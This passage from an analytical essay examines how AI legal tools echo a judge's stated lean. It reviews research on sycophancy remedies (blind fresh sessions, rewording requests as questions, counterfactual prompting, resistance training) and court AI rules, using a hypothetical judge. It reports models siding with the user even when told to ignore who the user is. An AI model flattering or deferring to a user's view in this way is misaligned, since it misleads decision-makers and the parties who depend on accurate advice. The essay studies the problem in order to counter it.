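This is a precedent for the worry, but it isn't evidence that the remedy improves verdicts. The comparison with a tool is also imperfect, because a junior judge who speaks second can keep the view she formed earlier, while a language model forms its answer with the lean already in its prompt. If the tool gave its answer first, that answer could anchor Judge Brandt, so she should write her note before reading it.

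An apparently easier safeguard is to let the decision-maker state an opinion and tell the tool to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree or an inheritance. Every prompt gave both parties' accounts in full. The researchers varied which account was labelled "my side" and which came first, then averaged the results across both orders.

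GPT-4.1 had to say in one word which party it sided with. Swapping which party was labelled as the user moved its preference by 9.3 logits on average, roughly the difference between a 1% and a 99% chance of naming a given party. The model still favoured the user when told to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party instead.

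The researchers then showed GPT-4.1 an answer from a fresh copy of itself that had read the same dispute with the parties given neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced the bias much more than any of the instructions did, but some bias remained. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user, and 76% when it didn't. A court should therefore give the judge the blind copy's answer without letting a tool that knows her lean rewrite it.

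The blind request also needs a new session. In a related test on decisions such as loans and promotions, researchers showed GPT-4.1 a person's race and gender, then gave it a version without those details and told it to consider only that version. On average, its answers were 7.3 logits from those it gave when it had never seen the details, compared with 3.9 when it had no such instruction. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may be better at disregarding what they have read, but a new session means the court doesn't have to rely on that.

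The main drawback is the time it takes the judge. In the earlier worked example, an independent tool disagreed with 29 of Judge Brandt's 100 leans, and she was wrong in 17 of those cases. If she spent an hour rereading the file after each disagreement, she would spend about 1.7 hours for every error she had a chance to correct. A Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year would spend about 216 hours a year rereading files. A court could limit the procedure to close points, where Judge Brandt's accuracy was 60% and the tool's was 70% in the earlier figures. The tool would then disagree with 46 of every 100 leans, and 28 of those 46 would be wrong.

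Nobody has shown that judges use such disagreements well. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people who committed to a view first still gave way to a wrong rating they saw afterwards. Writing down a view may also make a judge more attached to it, so recording a percentage is probably better than recording a verdict. The written record does let her see whether her view changed and ask which fact or argument changed it.

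### Changing the wording

Judges will often type their own requests, whatever the procedure says. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested whether the grammar of a request affects how sycophantic the answer is. They had a model turn each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine into ten statements, for and against, with different degrees of certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them all, and two of those models graded the answers for sycophancy.

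Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to the matching statements scored about 24 percentage points higher, and the scores rose as the user sounded more certain. "I believe" also drew more sycophancy than "the user believes".

The researchers then compared ways of treating the statements. The table shows their estimates in log-odds, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

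| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Instruction to answer without being sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turns the statement into a question, then answers it | 0.16 |
| A separate model writes the question and passes on only that | −0.55 |

The last method did best, which fits what Christian and Mazor found about fresh sessions. We can't use the estimates to calculate how often a tool follows a decision-maker's lean, because the graders scored flattery and validation as well as agreement. Part of the improvement may therefore be in tone. The study also used only single messages and covered no legal topics.

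Judge Brandt's original request might read:

> I am minded to find that the supplier waived the notice clause by sending its engineer. What do you think?

Turned into a question, it becomes:

> Did the supplier waive the notice clause by sending its engineer, or does the clause bar the claim?

The second half of that question goes beyond what Dubois and colleagues tested, but is included because Parikh's models agreed less often when a neutral question named both options. Software that does the rewriting might keep Judge Brandt's lean. The instruction in the study left questions unchanged, and a model might treat her whole message as a question because it ends with one. If she had written "I am minded to find waiver because the engineer admitted he knew about the clause", the software should drop the opinion and keep the admission. She should see the rewritten question before the tool answers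 it.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tried a remedy that leaves the lean in the prompt. They measured sycophancy by comparing a model's answers when the user leans each way. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is:

S = log₁₀(share of yes answers when the user leans yes ÷ share of yes answers when the user leans no)

A score of 0 means that the lean makes no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model says yes ten times as often when the user leans that way. The remedy makes the model reason in five steps, one of which is to work out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. The prompt also includes ten worked examples. For Judge Brandt, the five steps might look like this:

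> I am minded to find that the supplier waived the notice clause by sending its engineer. First, say which result my message suggests. Second, say what you would answer if I had said I was minded to enforce the clause. Third, work through the point from the file and the law. Fourth, answer without regard to my view. Fifth, weigh both possibilities and state your conclusion.

On contested debate questions where the user sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6 went from saying yes 25 times as often when the user leaned yes to saying it about 5% more often (its score fell from 1.40 to 0.02). The method worked less well on some other models. Gemma 3 4B still said yes more than twice as often when a confident user leaned that way, while Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected and said yes less than half as often.

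A plain instruction not to be sycophantic did worse than the five-step prompt, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. But models given the plain instruction had to answer in one word, while the five-step prompt contained much the same instruction along with the examples and room to reason. The opposite assumption may therefore explain only part of the five-step prompt's advantage.

Bhalla and Gligorić also checked whether the method simply made a model resist changing its answers. They ran this check only on Claude Sonnet, which still responded to evidence for or against a claim.

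If Judge Brandt can remove her lean from a request, a question is the better choice because it is shorter and gives the tool less to disregard. The five steps are more useful when the lean has to stay, for instance when she wants comments on a draft ruling. Neither rewrite corrects a one-sided choice of papers. A court could teach both methods. Pakistan's course changed which tasks judges gave JudgeGPT, but nobody has tested whether a course changes how judges phrase their requests.

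### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train a model to resist pressure to agree, so that the result doesn't depend on each judge's wording. But the model may then resist good evidence too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured resistance to pressure and resistance to good evidence separately in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

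When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and added "Are you sure?" When it had answered wrongly, the next message supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. A good model should keep its answer when the user merely questions it and change it when the note shows it is wrong. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after the note.

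The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned by 32.9 percentage points. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers the model corrected by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 when the user presented the note as her own view. Before this training, the model had corrected about 80% of its errors on similar questions after reading the note. Training it to follow evidence could have the opposite drawback. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of errors it corrected rose by 15 points, but the share of correct answers it abandoned also rose, by 11.7 points.

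The trade-off doesn't always occur. On trivia questions, resistance training improved Llama 3.1 on both goals. Training for both goals together also helped, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

To look for an explanation, Ma and colleagues ranked the models' neurons by how much they contributed to giving way under pressure, and separately by how much they contributed to updating on evidence. On one dataset, the two top-50 lists had 32 to 45 neurons in common, depending on the model. A change that weakens one behaviour will therefore often weaken the other. They tried to separate the two behaviours by adjusting the models' internal activity, with modest success.

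The risk for Judge Brandt is that a tool that keeps its answer when she writes "I am minded to find waiver" will also keep it when she writes "the engineer's email shows that his manager told him not to insist on written notice", which should change the answer. All four models also corrected fewer errors when the reference note was presented as the user's opinion, so she would do better to give the tool the email itself than to describe it.

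These were small models, and the notes always supported the right answer, whereas a party's evidence may not. Large commercial models may be better at telling pressure from evidence. But a court also needs to know whether a tool still responds to evidence, and a vendor that advertises only a fall in sycophancy leaves that out. A paired test that also changes a fact would measure this.

Vendors may have little commercial reason to go further. Cheng and colleagues warn that users' preference for agreeable AI gives developers an incentive to train for sycophancy. If a judge finds her court's new tool less pleasant to use, the reason may be that it defers to her less.

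### Showing more than one answer

A chat window normally shows one answer, although the same model might give a different one if asked again. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that this design makes it hard for judges to notice how unstable an answer is, and that a single answer can anchor them. They propose screens that show several answers from different models and differently worded prompts side by side, and highlight differences in the authorities they cite.

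ChainForge is a free research tool that sends many versions of a prompt to several models at once. It saves the prompts and answers in a timestamped file that others can reopen. Researchers used it to repeat Judge Newsom's landscaping queries from *Snell*. Google had replaced its Bard chatbot with Gemini three months before the court issued its decision, and the answer to his question changed with the model. Newsom had published the text of his chats, but not when he ran them.

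Other lawyers have suggested asking a chatbot for the strongest arguments on both sides. Nielsen and colleagues are wary of doing this in an ordinary chat window, because the judge still gets one version of each argument and may anchor on it. For long documents, they prefer software that highlights the important passages and leaves the full text on the screen. A summary of Pellow's statement might drop the fault report he signed on day three, but a judge skimming the highlighted text can still come across it.

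A comparison screen could run a paired test during ordinary work. It would show Judge Brandt, in three columns, the answers to her request as she typed it, with her lean removed, and with her lean reversed. If the first and third answers each supported the lean in their prompt, she would know to discount both.

The same screen could also mislead her. If she sent ten rewordings that all revealed her lean, ten supportive answers would look like strong confirmation. If the answers differed, she could pick the one she liked. The screen also adds much more to read, and a judge with three cases to finish that day may look only at the first column. Researchers have tested some similar interfaces on legal work, but there appears to be no trial in which judges decided cases with a comparison screen. For now, the best-supported benefit is the timestamped record, which lets other people repeat a query,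 as they did with *Snell*.

### What the official rules cover

Courts have written many rules on AI, nearly all of which address false output or the delegation of decisions. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), the guidance for English judges, is typical. It tells judges to check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them and to read the underlying documents themselves. It also warns of invented cases and bias in training data, and advises against using AI for legal analysis or for research the judge can't verify.

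The guidance does not mention tools that agree too readily. It comes closest when it notes that the quality of an answer depends partly on the prompt. It also suggests that AI tools may work best for "non-definitive confirmation of something". This is sensible advice about hallucination, since a judge is more likely to spot a false statement on a subject she knows, but it risks encouraging sycophancy because someone looking for confirmation already has a view and will probably reveal it. The guidance tells judges to turn off the chat history in public chatbots to protect confidential information, which may incidentally stop a lean from carrying over into later conversations.

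In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promises "strict safeguards and robust testing" as the English courts adopt AI tools. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, and that a steering group must assess each new product or use beforehand. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that pilots have tested the tools' reliability and how much human checking they need.

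The ban on displacing judicial reasoning could cover a tool that writes the reasons for a result the judge has picked. It applies less clearly to a tool that only repeats the judge's own reasoning. Approved tools must also have web access disabled, which protects confidential papers but makes the tools more dependent on the documents the judge chooses to upload.

American rules are similar. Interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI and recommends verifying its output. New York's state courts limit judges and staff to approved products and require training, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025).

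The National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Drafting emails carries minimal risk. Legal research and drafting opinions carry moderate risk and call for accuracy checks. Sentencing recommendations carry high risk and need a human decision. Automated decisions about prison or family relations carry unacceptable risk.

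That scheme puts research and drafting, the main ways a decision-maker's lean enters the tool, in the second-lowest group. A memo in that group could leave out the best case for the supplier and still pass the check.

California's SB 574, a bill to ban delegating decisions to AI, passed the state Senate in January 2026. Its status since then is unclear, and accounts differ on whom it covers. The R Street Institute says the ban applies to judges, while arbitration lawyers say it applies to arbitrators. Under either description, a decision-maker could still rely on a tool that always agreed with her.

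| Rule | Main protection | How it would treat a tool that echoes the judge |
|---|---|---|
| English guidance, 2025 | Judges check accuracy and read the documents | Notes that prompts affect quality, but suggests using AI for confirmation |
| English position statement, 2026 | Approved tools, testing, and a judge who approves each output | Could catch it if the testing includes changes of lean |
| US federal interim guidance, 2025 | Verification, and no delegation of core functions | No specific protection |
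| National Center for State Courts | More human control as the risk rises | Checks the accuracy of research and drafts |
| California SB 574 | No delegation of decisions | No protection, since the human still decides |

A court could fill the gap with a short guideline, such as "When you want a second opinion, do not tell the tool which result you favour." This is easier to follow than a general duty to exercise independent judgment, but it would be just as hard to enforce.

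### A human with the final say

All these rules rely on a person making or approving the decision. This helps because the judge can hear evidence the tool never receives, and the losing party knows who is responsible. In Dane County, the commissioner also ordered less unnecessary cash bail than the risk tool's recommendations alone would have produced. But human review protects the parties from a bad answer from the tool only if the judge is able and willing to reject it.

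Sycophancy defeats the approval requirement in a different way from automation bias. If the tool always follows Judge Brandt's lean, she never has to override it. She can give every approval the rules require and still be no more accurate than she was without the tool.

The public may not distinguish careful human review of an AI recommendation from cursory review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) reported two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions on bail, sentencing and arbitration. People generally see a machine's decisions as less fair than a human judge's. That gap disappeared when a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority, even if the human barely examined it. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

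The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight can make a flawed process look legitimate. Their participants rated procedures as outsiders, and a supplier who had just lost £40,000 might care more about how careful the judge's review was. The study also measured perceived fairness, not the quality of the decisions. Even so, its findings undermine the common argument that courts need human review to maintain public confidence. If a signature produces nearly as much confidence as a careful review, a court can't use public confidence to judge whether its reviews are careful.

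### Testing the tool without watching the judge

A court could learn a lot by logging every request, as Pakistan's does, and looking for signs that the tool follows its users' leanings. But judges have good reasons to object. A log would show that Judge Brandt leaned towards Pellow on Monday and towards the supplier on Wednesday, and a losing party would want to see it. Court leaders could use it to find judges whose views they disliked. If a ministry held the log, the government would have a record of how judges think about cases against it.

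Judges who expect their AI use to be monitored may also switch to private accounts. One US federal judge already receives AI research findings from a spouse, and this would not appear in any court log.

English practice strongly favours the judge's privacy. The 2025 guidance says that judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025) records that when a member of the House of Lords asked about safeguards, the justice minister Baroness Levitt replied that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies. Parties may face a stricter rule, because the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, wants them to declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare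 AI use"* (2026).

There is a case for treating AI use in witness statements differently from AI use by judges. A witness statement is supposed to contain the witness's own evidence, and AI can change the wording without anyone knowing. A judge publishes reasons, which the parties can challenge on appeal. But those reasons don't show what she asked the tool or whether its support was any evidence that she was right, so an appeal is a poor substitute for checking how she used it.

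Much of the conflict disappears if the court audits the tool without using any judge's requests. Lawyers could write 100 invented disputes and run each in six versions, varying the lean and one decisive fact as in the test of Pellow's file. At JudgeGPT's average of 58 cents per conversation, the 600 requests would cost about $350, though the lawyers' time would cost more. The English steering group could require such a test before it approves a product, and publish the results.

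The court would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model or the system prompt, since an answer can change with the model, as it did in *Snell*. It should also keep some of the disputes secret, because a vendor that knew them all could tune its product to pass.

A court needs some real requests to learn how judges phrase them, because invented disputes can't show this. Judges could volunteer requests from closed cases, and staff who answer to the judiciary could remove the names, rerun the requests without the judge's lean, and delete them afterwards. They should publish one figure for the whole court and none for individual judges. In a court with only four or five judges, even that figure might reveal too much, so several small courts would need to pool their requests.
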